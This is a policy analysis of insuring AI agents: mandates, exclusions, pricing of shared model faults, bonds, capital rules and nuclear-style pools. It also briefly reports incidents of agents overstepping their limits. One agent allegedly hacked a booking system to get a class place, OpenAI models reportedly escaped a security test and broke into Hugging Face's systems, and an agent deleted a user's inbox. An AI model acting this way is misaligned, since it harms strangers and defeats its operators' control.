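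Trout accepts that this happens and thinks changing the law is the best remedy. If a company owes compensation regardless of fault, it can do less to reduce the bill through legal defence and more through safer engineering. Requiring companies to report incidents also makes the incidents harder to hide.

But he disputes how much cyber insurers have failed. They used to depend on lengthy annual questionnaires, and now they continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses. They have also agreed on some basic precautions, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press likewise credits nervous insurers with making it standard. CSIS, however, says the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the verification insurers needed to control risk as well as price it. Scanning a server from outside can find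 an unpatched program, but it can't show what an employee's AI agent has permission to do.

Crude pricing may still correct one of the two decisions that limited assets distort, which is how many agents to deploy. In the earlier example of a fault shared by every agent, each agent beyond the first 1,000 adds an average of $100 a year in harm but nothing to the damages the invoicing company expects to pay. An insurer that knows only the number of agents can charge $100 a year for each one. The company then has no reason to add an agent that earns less than the harm it does, although it gets no reward for testing its agents more thoroughly. Trout makes the same point about frontier developers, and it is probably his best answer to Schwarcz and Wolff.

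### A few developers or every operator?

To determine when insurance reduces harm, Trout first considers how badly factors such as judgment-proofness, competition or overconfidence distort incentives without it. Trout then considers whether insurers could correct those incentives and would find it worthwhile, which depends on the customer, the risk, the kind of insurer and how much competition the insurer faces.

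Trout applies this to two possible mandates. A broad, shallow one would require many developers and the firms that deploy their models to carry perhaps $100 million of cover against a wide range of harms. Several insurers would compete for the business and might underprice it to win customers and gather claims data. Because their exposure would be spread over so many policies, they would do little to improve any one customer's safety. They would also exclude catastrophes unless the law forbade it.

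Trout prefers a mandate that applies only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. Insurers couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure, attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or system-wide failures caused by widespread use of AI agents. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. He thinks nobody would offer much more than $500 million.

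Trout's solution to that shortage is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The developers would insure one another, so each would have a reason to object to another's reckless risks. A safety technique that the mutual paid for would benefit all its members, which would solve the problem of rivals copying research for free. Engineers on loan from the developers could supply expertise that ordinary insurers lack. Trout says that most of the prominent cases of insurers successfully acting as regulators involve mutuals, and that even sceptics accept they can reduce losses. If the developers refused to form a mutual, the government could compel ordinary insurers to cover them jointly, at a higher price. The nuclear industry uses both arrangements.

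The mandate would bar developers from using a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Otherwise, a company as large as Google or Microsoft could satisfy the law by moving money between its own divisions. Its captive couldn't judge the risk independently or refuse the parent. A captive also couldn't make rival developers coordinate, and smaller developers would have to pay whatever outside insurers charged.

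Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which competes to help insurers price AI risk and to provide AI cover. The company would benefit from general enthusiasm for AI insurance, though perhaps not from a monopoly owned by the developers. He says that he completed the research before joining the company and that the company didn't pay for it. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research.

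The members of a mutual of frontier developers could all be too optimistic about risk. They would also be few, and might be reluctant to punish one another. Trout would require the insurer to have a high rating for financial strength, so that outside analysts would check whether it was undercharging. He also warns that a monopoly insurer could do harm under a negligence rule. Courts often judge a company's care by the standard practice in its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry might prefer that standard to stay low. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

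The narrow mandate wouldn't cover the invoicing company. It would apply to firms that, by Trout's estimate, can mostly pay for very large accidents already, and it is meant mainly to address their race for market share and their neglect of safety research. A mandate meant to correct judgment-proofness among small operators would have to look more like the broad one he rejects. He objects that insurers under the broad mandate would do little to improve each customer's care. But they would still charge for each agent, require basic precautions such as payment limits, and compensate victims, and on the figures in the example those effects are worth having.

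### Who must insure, and for how much?

In 1927, Massachusetts became the first US state to require car insurance, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. The rule is simple because almost any car can injure a stranger. Many AI agents only draft text that a person reads before sending, and requiring insurance for all of them would impose paperwork for little benefit. It would be more sensible to base the requirement on what an agent may do without approval, such as moving money or changing other people's records. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, also recommend compulsory insurance only for certain applications of AI.

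The required cover can be less than the worst possible loss. Suppose the law required the invoicing company to carry $5 million of cover, half the harm it could do, and the insurer could observe its care. The company would have $7 million at stake between its premium and its own assets. It would spend $194,591 on care, which would leave about a 1.4% chance of an accident, compared with 1% under full cover. Victims would recover $7 million of their $10 million loss. If the insurer couldn't observe care, the low limit would even help, because the company would still lose its own $2 million in an accident and so would keep spending $69,315 on care.

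If inspecting an operator properly cost $20,000, an insurer could justify it for a $100,000 premium but not for a $2,000 one, so insurers would send most small operators a questionnaire instead. They could reduce the cost of inspection by relying on data that a model developer or cloud company already collects, as some cyber insurers do.

More liability insurance also may not be worth its price. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld observes that liability insurers often pay for injuries that the victim's own policy, such as health insurance, already covers. He argues that this duplication would grow if courts held businesses strictly liable for harm from AI, and that people would pay for it through higher prices. They would be worse off if the safety gains were worth less than the extra cost. His argument is weaker when an AI agent empties the account of someone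 who had no insurance of their own.

### Deliberate harm and refused claims

Liability policies usually exclude harm the customer intended, and Shavell notes that courts may refuse to enforce insurance for conduct that violates public policy. The exclusion for intended harm is hard to apply to AI agents. The agent that allegedly hacked a fitness company's booking system seems to have acted deliberately, in the ordinary sense, but its operator may only have wanted a place in the class. If an insurer could treat the agent's plan as the operator's intention, the policy would not cover some of the accidents that make agents dangerous.

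Weil and colleagues distinguish between a user who tells an AI system to cause harm, which is an intentional wrong, and one who gives it instructions that create an unreasonable risk, which is negligence. A mandate could likewise let insurers exclude only harm that a person intended. Even then, if the operator is judgment-proof, the exclusion would penalize the victim rather than the operator. If a two-person company with $2 million told its agents to steal, the victim could collect at most that amount. A law could instead require the insurer to pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the operator. Honest operators would bear some of the cost through their premiums.

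Insurers may also refuse to pay when a customer has lied or broken the terms of the policy. According to the Cato Institute article, insurers often find it cheaper to accept the answers on an application and investigate only if there is a claim. The threat of losing cover encourages customers to tell the truth. But if the invoicing company falsely said that a person approved every payment, and the insurer cancelled the policy after an accident, strangers would lose $8 million because of a lie they knew nothing about. Only the insurer could have checked the answer in advance, and making it pay strangers regardless would give it a reason to do so.

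### Operators abroad

A government can stop an uninsured car at the roadside, but an operator can run agents against local bank accounts from another country and may not be identifiable.

Shipping offers a partial solution. CSIS points out that nearly all major oil ports refuse to let a tanker dock without liability insurance, wherever its owner is based. The ports can enforce this requirement because every tanker needs a port. When the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it.

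AI agents also depend on companies that could ask for proof of insurance. A developer could require it before giving an operator access to a model for high-risk work, and a bank could require it before letting an agent send payments. These checks would cover a foreign operator that rents its model from a large American company, but not one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers and breaks into systems instead of asking for access. Such an operator is unlikely to buy insurance under any law. Weil and colleagues make a similar point about terrorists, whom liability can't deter because courts can't reach enough of their assets.

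### Mandates proposed and enacted

California already requires companies that test one kind of AI system, driverless cars, to show that they have $5 million of insurance, a bond for that amount or the means to insure themselves.

Broader mandates have made less progress. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 without compulsory insurance, and later withdrew it. Tech Policy Press reports that the Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal.

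California's working group suggested insurance as a policy tool in its draft report, but SB 53, the AI safety law the state passed in September 2025, didn't make it compulsory. The law requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it doesn't focus on liability for harm, unlike SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI official, think this approach would work better than new rules. Relying on liability without requiring insurance leaves the judgment-proof problem unchanged for a company with $2 million.

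Like Weil and Trout, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, on the model of nuclear power. CSIS thinks the comparison has limits, because nuclear insurance covers about a hundred American reactors at known sites under a single regulator. It recommends an incident database, talks between state and federal regulators, a government backstop for catastrophic losses, and licensed organisations to verify how companies use AI, but not an insurance mandate. China has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier to obtain, which CSIS describes as a way to speed up adoption.

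These measures address a problem that a mandate would make more urgent, because an operator that could not find an insurer for its agents could not legally deploy them.

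## Will insurers cover AI agents?

In late 2026 the two-founder invoicing company might find $10 million of cover for its agents, because a few specialist insurers offer more than that. But most ordinary insurers either have never priced the risk or are preparing to exclude it. Even the specialists tend to exclude faults that would affect many operators at once.

### What ordinary policies cover

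Most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells explicit cover, so it gains if businesses doubt their existing policies.

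Those doubts are reasonable, because the common policies fit agents badly. The table mostly follows Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Likely gap when an agent does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, defamation | Often excludes software and technical services |
| Technology errors and omissions | Losses from faulty software | Excludes injury and property damage |
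| Cyber | Data breaches | May not cover an agent's own decisions |

General liability insurance would probably not pay if the invoicing company's agents debited strangers' accounts, because they would have injured nobody and broken nothing. Technology errors and omissions cover seems more likely to pay. Cyber cover might pay if the agents had broken into an account, but the insurer could dispute who did it. CSIS describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI. A review with input from about 700 security chiefs then advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". A policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover a rogue agent.

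Businesses and AI developers may also disagree about whose policy should pay. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a likely dispute in which the business blames the agent's developer, and the developer replies that the business gave the agent too much access.

### The new exclusions

Many US insurers take their standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies:

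- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies on a firm's products and completed work.

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, gives the definition of generative AI that all three forms use. The definition covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text or code, so it includes AI agents that run on language models. In July Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

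The January forms would make little difference to strangers who lost money to the invoicing company's agents, since general liability insurance would probably not have paid them anyway. Exclusions from professional policies matter more. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written one for errors and omissions, directors and officers, and fiduciary policies that removes cover for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". CSIS objects that a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI. If the defendant is judgment-proof, that hurts the plaintiff too. A lawyer suing the invoicing company would want to keep AI out of the complaint, but would hardly be able to, because the company's only business is running AI agents.

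More than 60 property and casualty insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have filed to use AI exclusions. According to an April news report cited by CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41%, with outright refusals below 1%. Both figures could be right if they cover different filings or if many requests were still pending.

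An insurer allowed to exclude AI may still choose to cover it, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. A Verisk executive who helped write the forms said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expects rapid adoption but notes that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive. Some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead. Exclusions can also be hard to enforce. The cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff points out in Tufts Now that it may be difficult to prove AI played any part in a cyberattack.

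### What the specialists sell

AIUC covers each customer for up to $50 million if the customer's agents meet its safety standard, AIUC-1. The standard includes quarterly tests by outsiders. Trout and colleagues describe how such a programme should work. Auditors first check safeguards, such as limits on the tools an agent can use and plans for handing decisions to a person. Testers then measure how often the agents fail at realistic tasks, and attack them to see how much damage they can do. A customer that doesn't fix the problems found pays more or loses its cover.

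Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask about precautions such as the "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and either communicating externally or making important changes. The invoicing company's agents have all three, because they read suppliers' messages, log in to accounts and send payments. The company would have to redesign its service to follow the rule.

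Other specialist insurers might turn the invoicing company away. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers financial loss, injury and property damage caused by AI. But according to Big I, it does not yet insure firms that sell AI as a service or build applications by modifying general-purpose models. A business that hired the invoicing company could buy a Testudo policy more easily than the invoicing company could. AXA XL's AI cover is for firms that use their own generative models, but the invoicing company rents one.

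Armilla, backed by Lloyd's syndicates, sells up to $25 million of cover for inaccurate or underperforming AI. Munich Re's aiSure works much like a warranty, paying when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Such a policy protects the buyer but may do nothing for third parties harmed by the system. In June 2026, CFC instead added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing products.

A $50 million limit is five times the harm the invoicing company could do, so small operators are more likely to have trouble affording cover or qualifying for it than finding a high enough limit. The limits are far too low for the largest companies. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle one copyright case. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate on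 data and standards.

### Why the risk is hard to price

To price a policy, an insurer estimates how often accidents happen and what they cost, then adds its expenses and a return on the capital it keeps for bad years. Every part of this is difficult when the policy covers AI agents.

If an insurer covers 1,000 operators for a year and ten have an accident, it would estimate the risk at 1%, but with so few accidents the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. An insurer with 200 customers would need five years to collect that much evidence, and by then its customers would be running very different agents. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold between annual renewals.

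Old data could make premiums too high or too low. AIUC's analysis of public data from 2023 to 2025 found that each year AI incidents roughly doubled while usage grew about four and a half times, so incidents per use fell by about 80% in two years. An insurer still using the 2023 rate would have charged about five times too much for each use. But the worst incidents also became more serious, so the insurer would have underestimated their cost. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

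The cost of an accident also varies enormously. CSIS compares two cases in which an AI system confidently made false statements. Air Canada lost C$812 because its chatbot invented a refund policy, while a solar company is claiming $110 million from Google over false statements in AI search summaries. An insurer can learn very little about the cost of the next case from the average of such cases.

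Trout and colleagues propose testing agents instead of waiting for losses. An insurer could run the invoicing company's agents on thousands of simulated invoices, count the mistakes, and use data from the model's developer to see how heavily the company uses the agents. This should work well for common errors. But if the company makes a million payments a year, a 1% annual chance of disaster means one disaster per 100 million payments, and a few thousand simulated invoices would almost certainly miss it. Deliberate attacks on the system are more likely to find the fault that would cause the disaster, but they don't show how often it would occur in normal use.

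### When every operator depends on one model

Even an insurer that knew each operator's exact risk could go bankrupt if it ignored shared faults. Suppose it covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. Its expected losses total $10 million a year.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect between 5 and 15 of them in most years, and $20 million would cover every claim in all but about one year in 650. Now suppose that all the operators use the same model, and the only danger is a fault in it that has a 1% chance of appearing each year. If the fault appears, every operator causes a loss and the insurer owes $1 billion. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money to be able to pay every claim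 when the fault appears.

That money comes from premiums and investors. The table assumes that investors want an average return of 10% a year and that the insurer has no other expenses.

| | Independent accidents | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10m | $10m |
| Money the insurer needs | $20m | $1,000m |
| From investors | $9.1m | $900m |
| From premiums | $10.9m | $100m |
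| Premium per operator | $10,900 | $100,000 |

If the operators' agents shared a fault, each operator would pay $100,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Nine tenths of that premium would go to investors for keeping $900 million available to pay claims.

Real operators fall between these extremes. Some accidents come from their own mistakes, and they don't all use the same model. But Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply more than 80% of deployments. If the 1,000 operators were split evenly among three models that failed independently, the insurer would need about $333 million to cover the failure of one model a year. Many firms that build AI applications keep a second developer's model as a backup, which helps if the first model stops working but not if it has already sent the wrong payments.

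An insurer could ignore the shared fault, charge $10,900 and hold only $20 million in capital. It would make a profit in 99 years out of 100 and take customers from any rival that charged $100,000. When the fault appeared, it would pay only 2 cents of each dollar it owed. The mandate would then have moved the judgment-proof problem from the operators to their insurer. A mandate therefore needs a regulator that requires insurers to account for shared models when they calculate how much capital to hold.

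For now, insurers deal with shared faults by keeping limits low and excluding losses from failures of the underlying model. These exclusions make policies affordable but leave strangers unprotected against the accidents that could hurt the most people. The exclusions may also be hard to apply, because someone has to decide whether the model or the operator's settings caused the loss. Li describes how OpenClaw, the open-source agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not easy, even with only one user and one inbox.

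### Have insurers managed this before?

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risks.

Trout's history of catastrophic risks partly supports them. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet US cyber insurers paid only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims and related costs. Trout considers 40% to 60% a normal target, so the insurers had charged more than enough. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to earlier levels. He attributes the rise mainly to the pandemic.

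Cyber insurers achieved this partly by covering little. Trout notes that their policies have extensive exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, and 28% of the loss in an average breach at an insured business. A similar market for AI agents could be profitable for insurers and still leave most victims unpaid.

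Terrorism shows what can happen when insurers overlook a risk. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Construction projects and airlines stalled until governments stepped in. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares the largest losses. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after IRA bombings in London drove reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, out of the market. Nuclear power also needed government backing for its insurance.

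Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, even with little data, but fail badly when they haven't. Insurers already know that a popular model might fail, so they have a chance to price that risk before it happens. They may be less prepared for a chain of errors among agents from different companies, which very few researchers study. Silent cover for agents is also uncomfortably similar to terrorism cover before 2001, because insurers carry the risk without charging for it.

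### Four proposals from CSIS

CSIS makes four proposals for how the government could help this market develop faster. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea behind the fourth, paid for the research.

The first proposal is a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but the law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The database would give insurers a longer record of losses, though the older entries would quickly go out of date.

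Second, state insurance commissioners would work with federal officials to decide how broad exclusions should be and to identify the risks that businesses can't insure. They would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's ordered its insurers to do this for cyber risks in 2019. Some insurers would probably respond by excluding AI, but an operator would at least find out before an accident, rather than after one, that it had no cover.

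The third proposal is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that affect many policyholders at once. CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that.

In the example of 1,000 operators with a shared fault, suppose insurers paid the first $100 million and the government paid the other $900 million. Insurers would need far less capital and could charge each operator $10,000. A fair price for the government's share would be $9,000 per operator, so each would pay $19,000 in total instead of $100,000. The government can charge less because it can borrow after a disaster instead of keeping $900 million ready. If it charged nothing, taxpayers would pay an average of $9 million a year for harm caused by the agents, and operators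 would have less reason to limit how many they ran. Trout and colleagues warn that the US terrorism insurance scheme works as a subsidy in much this way.

Finally, CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify that AI systems meet safety standards. Connecticut has passed a law to license up to five of them in a pilot starting in July 2027. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the verifiers would need a public licence and couldn't own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier that depends on its clients for repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

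### What if nobody sells the cover?

If no insurer sold the cover, requiring it would amount to a ban. Without insurance, the invoicing company costs society $569,315 a year, so a ban does good only if the company's service is worth less than that. A ban would also favour large companies if the law let them rely on their own assets instead of buying insurance.

A legislature would do better to lower the requirement for everyone to an amount that insurers are willing to sell than to exempt operators that insurers turn down, because insurers would be most likely to turn down the riskiest ones. It could then raise the requirement as the market grows. In the earlier example, when the insurer could observe the company's care, half of full cover achieved about three quarters of the improvement in safety spending.

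The government could also sell the insurance itself. China's state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for generative AI, but only for claims over intellectual property, likeness and reputation. A state insurer could offer a policy to every operator, but it would find it as hard as a private insurer does to see how carefully operators run their agents. It would also face political pressure to keep premiums low for small businesses.

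These problems would be smaller if the government insured only against faults in widely used models, which private insurers are least able to cover. Private insurers could then insure each operator against its own mistakes, at a price based on its permissions, payment limits and test results.

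## What would minimum capital, bonds and industry pools add?

If insurers won't cover AI agents, a legislature can still require operators to show in some other way that they could pay for harm. An operator might have to hold a minimum amount of its own capital, lock money away in a deposit, or buy a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the operator doesn't. Operators could also form a pool and pay for one another's accidents. All of these make money available to victims, but they differ in who loses that money after an accident, and therefore in who has a reason to prevent one.

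### Who holds the money and who loses it

A minimum capital rule lets the invoicing company keep the money and use it in the business, as long as its assets exceed its debts by the required amount. Its owners lose the money if there is an accident. But the money may not be there for the victims if the company has made losses, paid dividends since the last inspection, or borrowed from a lender who gets paid first. A deposit avoids this because a bank or public agency holds the money, but the company can't use it for anything else.

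With a surety bond, the surety pays the victims and can then recover the money from the operator. Suppose the company with $2 million has a $10 million bond and its agents do $10 million of harm. The surety pays the victims the full $10 million, recovers $2 million from the company and loses the other $8 million. The company loses as much as it would have without the bond, so it still spends $69,315 a year on care. Full insurance from an insurer that couldn't observe the company's care would have cut that spending to zero.

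A fair fee would have to cover the surety's average loss of $400,000 a year. To reduce that loss, the surety might ask the two founders to pledge $1 million each of their own money. They would then have $4 million at stake, so the company would spend $138,629 on care and the chance of an accident would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The fair fee would fall to $150,000. The founders would be better off by about $181,000 a year on average, and strangers would be safer because the founders had given up part of the protection of limited liability.

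| Arrangement | Who holds the money before an accident | Who bears the loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | The operator | The operator's owners |
| Deposit | A bank or public agency | The operator's owners |
| Surety bond | The surety | The operator as far as it can repay, then the surety |
| Full liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer |
| Industry pool | The members, until the pool bills them | All the members |

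### A $5 million capital requirement

Suppose the law requires any company that runs agents like these to have $5 million in capital, half the harm the agents could cause. If the founders raise another $3 million from investors, the company has $5 million to lose and spends $160,944 on care. The chance of an accident falls to 2%, and the social cost falls from $569,315 to $360,944. Victims recover half their losses instead of a fifth.

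The company still deploys a little too readily. Its own costs are $260,944, so it would offer a service worth $300,000 that costs society $360,944.

If the founders can't raise the $3 million, the rule keeps them out of the market. Suppose their service would earn $500,000 a year. Without the rule, they would offer it and spend $69,315 on care, and society would lose $69,315 a year on balance. The rule prevents that loss. But with efficient care, the service would cost society $330,259, so the rule also gives up a possible gain of $169,741.

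Raising the extra $3 million would also cost $60,000 a year if the money had to sit in safe assets that earned 2 percentage points a year less than investors could get elsewhere for the same risk. The service would still be worth offering at that cost. If the gap were above about 4.6 points, it would no longer be worth offering, but the founders would go ahead because strangers would still bear part of the harm.

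### Capital or insurance?

In the main model of his 2005 paper, Shavell assumes that people can't add to their assets. A minimum asset requirement then keeps out those who would take the least care, but makes nobody more careful. Shavell finds that some requirement is worthwhile if the average benefit to would-be operators is less than the average harm they would do without any care. In the invoicing example, that harm is $1 million a year.

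The best capital requirement is always lower than the harm. A company with $9.9 million takes almost the same care as one with $10 million, and its service costs society about $5 a year more. Excluding it would save almost nothing and could lose a valuable service. If owners can raise capital, the best requirement is higher, because fewer worthwhile operators have to leave. It still tends to be less than the full harm, because capital is costly. If capital costs an extra 2% a year, the best requirement for the invoicing company is $5 million.

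Shavell compares the minimum capital rule with one that operators may meet with any mix of assets and insurance. The mixed rule is better if insurers can observe how much care operators take. The company with $2 million could then stay in business for a premium of about $100,000 and would take efficient care. The capital rule would force it to raise $3 million or leave the market.

If insurers can't observe care, either rule may be better. Shavell points out that insurance, besides creating the usual moral hazard, leaves an operator with less to lose once it has paid the premium. Suppose the company with $2 million buys cover only for losses above its own assets and pays the premium out of those assets. The premium is about $630,000, which leaves $1.37 million at stake. The company then spends about $31,500 on care, less than half of what it would spend uninsured.

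Shavell gives one example that favors minimum asset requirements and another that favors compulsory insurance. In the insurance example, an activity has a 10% chance of doing $100 of harm however careful people are. The expected harm is $10, so people who would gain $15 from the activity should take part and people who would gain only $5 should not. An asset requirement must be $50 to deter the people who would gain $5, but it also excludes people who would gain $15 and have less than $50. Compulsory insurance costs everyone $10, which deters the people who would gain $5 and lets the others take part if they have $10 for the premium.

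In the other example, people have assets of either $20 or $50, and care costing $2.49 cuts the chance of $100 of harm from 15% to 10%. An asset requirement of $50 works well because it excludes the poorer group, who would not take care, while the richer group does. An insurance requirement high enough to keep out the poorer group would also make the richer group insure, and paying the premiums would leave them with too little at stake for care to be worthwhile. This result depends on a tiny margin, since care saves someone with $50 only a cent more than it costs. The example shows that an asset requirement can work better than an insurance requirement, but it isn't evidence that it usually does.

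A hybrid could avoid some of these problems. Seshimo (2024), in *Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves*, proposes compulsory insurance that pays only after a company has used up all its assets, much like the policy Weil prefers. Seshimo argues that companies would then choose to raise enough equity to cover the largest liability they expect.

The invoicing company would have a reason to raise more capital if it paid its premiums out of revenue. With $2 million in assets, its care, expected losses and premium total $569,315 a year, compared with $360,944 if it had $5 million. Raising the first $3 million from investors would therefore save it $208,371 a year. Another $5 million would save only $30,685 more, so the company would raise that too only if the capital cost less than about 0.6% a year. If capital cost 2%, the company would stop at $5 million even if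 no law required that amount.

### When care limits the damage

Shavell's model covers care that makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, adapt it to care that makes accidents less severe. In their version, an operator takes efficient care if its assets are at or above a threshold, and otherwise takes none. The threshold equals the harm an accident would still cause under efficient care, plus the cost of that care divided by the chance of an accident.

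Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 5%, and the $40,000 system that reverses mistaken payments would cut the damage from $10 million to $1.5 million. A company would install the system once it had $2.3 million in capital, which is the $1.5 million in remaining damage plus $800,000 (the system's $40,000 price divided by 5%). A company with $2 million would leave the system out, because its average loss would be $100,000 without it and $115,000 with it, including the price. With another $300,000 in capital, the company would install the system, and the social cost would fall from $500,000 to $115,000.

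Capital rules are therefore easy to get wrong. Raising the requirement from $1 million to $2 million would make no operator more careful. Setting it at $1.5 million wouldn't either, though a regulator who had studied only accidents at careful companies might think that enough. Kim and Koh show that the best requirement may have to exceed the harm that careful operators do. Shavell's advice to admit some judgment-proof operators may no longer hold, because it is better to exclude everyone below the switching point if careless operators do enough harm.

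Kim and Koh agree with Shavell that letting operators use insurance to meet a minimum asset requirement works at least as well as requiring assets alone. They recommend setting the requirement at least as high when insurance counts towards it as when it doesn't. But the insurance in their model pays a fixed sum after any accident, and operators keep whatever victims don't claim, which rewards them for limiting the damage. Ordinary liability insurance pays only what the operator owes, so it doesn't provide that reward, and an insurer would have to check that the company had installed the system.

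### How bonds fall behind

A bond protects victims only up to its face value, and governments tend to leave that value unchanged for decades. The US Bureau of Land Management, which oversees oil and gas leases on federal land, kept its minimum bond at $10,000 per lease from 1960 until 2024, when it adopted a rule raising the minimum to $150,000. Plugging even a cheap well typically costs about twice the old minimum, and a lease may have many wells. A producer with a $10,000 bond and a $100,000 plugging bill could save $90,000 by going out of business. The Texas guarantee rule achieved its strong results by making firms that had no guarantee buy one, so those results don't show that a bond works regardless of its size.

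A bond for AI agents would probably become outdated much faster than a bond for plugging a well. The cost of plugging a well rises with wages, but AI agents gain new abilities every few months, and an operator can give them access to another thousand accounts in a day. The required amount would have to change whenever an agent's model or permissions changed, without needing a new law each time.

### California's rule for driverless cars

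California's rule for testing driverless cars is a close precedent for AI agents, because it covers machines that act on their own and can injure strangers. A manufacturer must prove it could pay $5 million in judgments for injury, death or property damage. The December 2025 draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) allows it to do so with insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance, but not with a cash deposit in place of the bond. A manufacturer may not test if its proof lapses.

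Self-insurance amounts to a minimum capital rule. The California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance* requires audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years. A start-up that raised $50 million last month would therefore have to buy insurance or a bond.

California adopted new rules in April 2026 that also allow autonomous heavy trucks. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that manufacturers must still use one of the same three means to prove they can pay.

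A 2012 law set the $5 million requirement, and prices have risen by more than 40% since. The requirement applies to each manufacturer, so a company with five cars needs the same proof as one with five hundred. That amount may be plenty for a single crash, but it could be far too little for a software fault that affected a whole fleet.

Enforcement would be the hardest part to copy. A manufacturer needs a permit and must give the DMV each vehicle's identification number, licence plate and software version. The police can stop a car that isn't on the list. AI agents have no licence plates, and an operator can start a new one in seconds. A regulator could more easily require proof from the operator than from each agent, and could rely on banks and model developers to check it, as with insurance.

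### The nuclear pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the US nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and since the 1970s reactor owners have belonged to a pool that shares the cost of the worst ones. Each reactor site must carry $500 million in private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, which provides another $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims any more.

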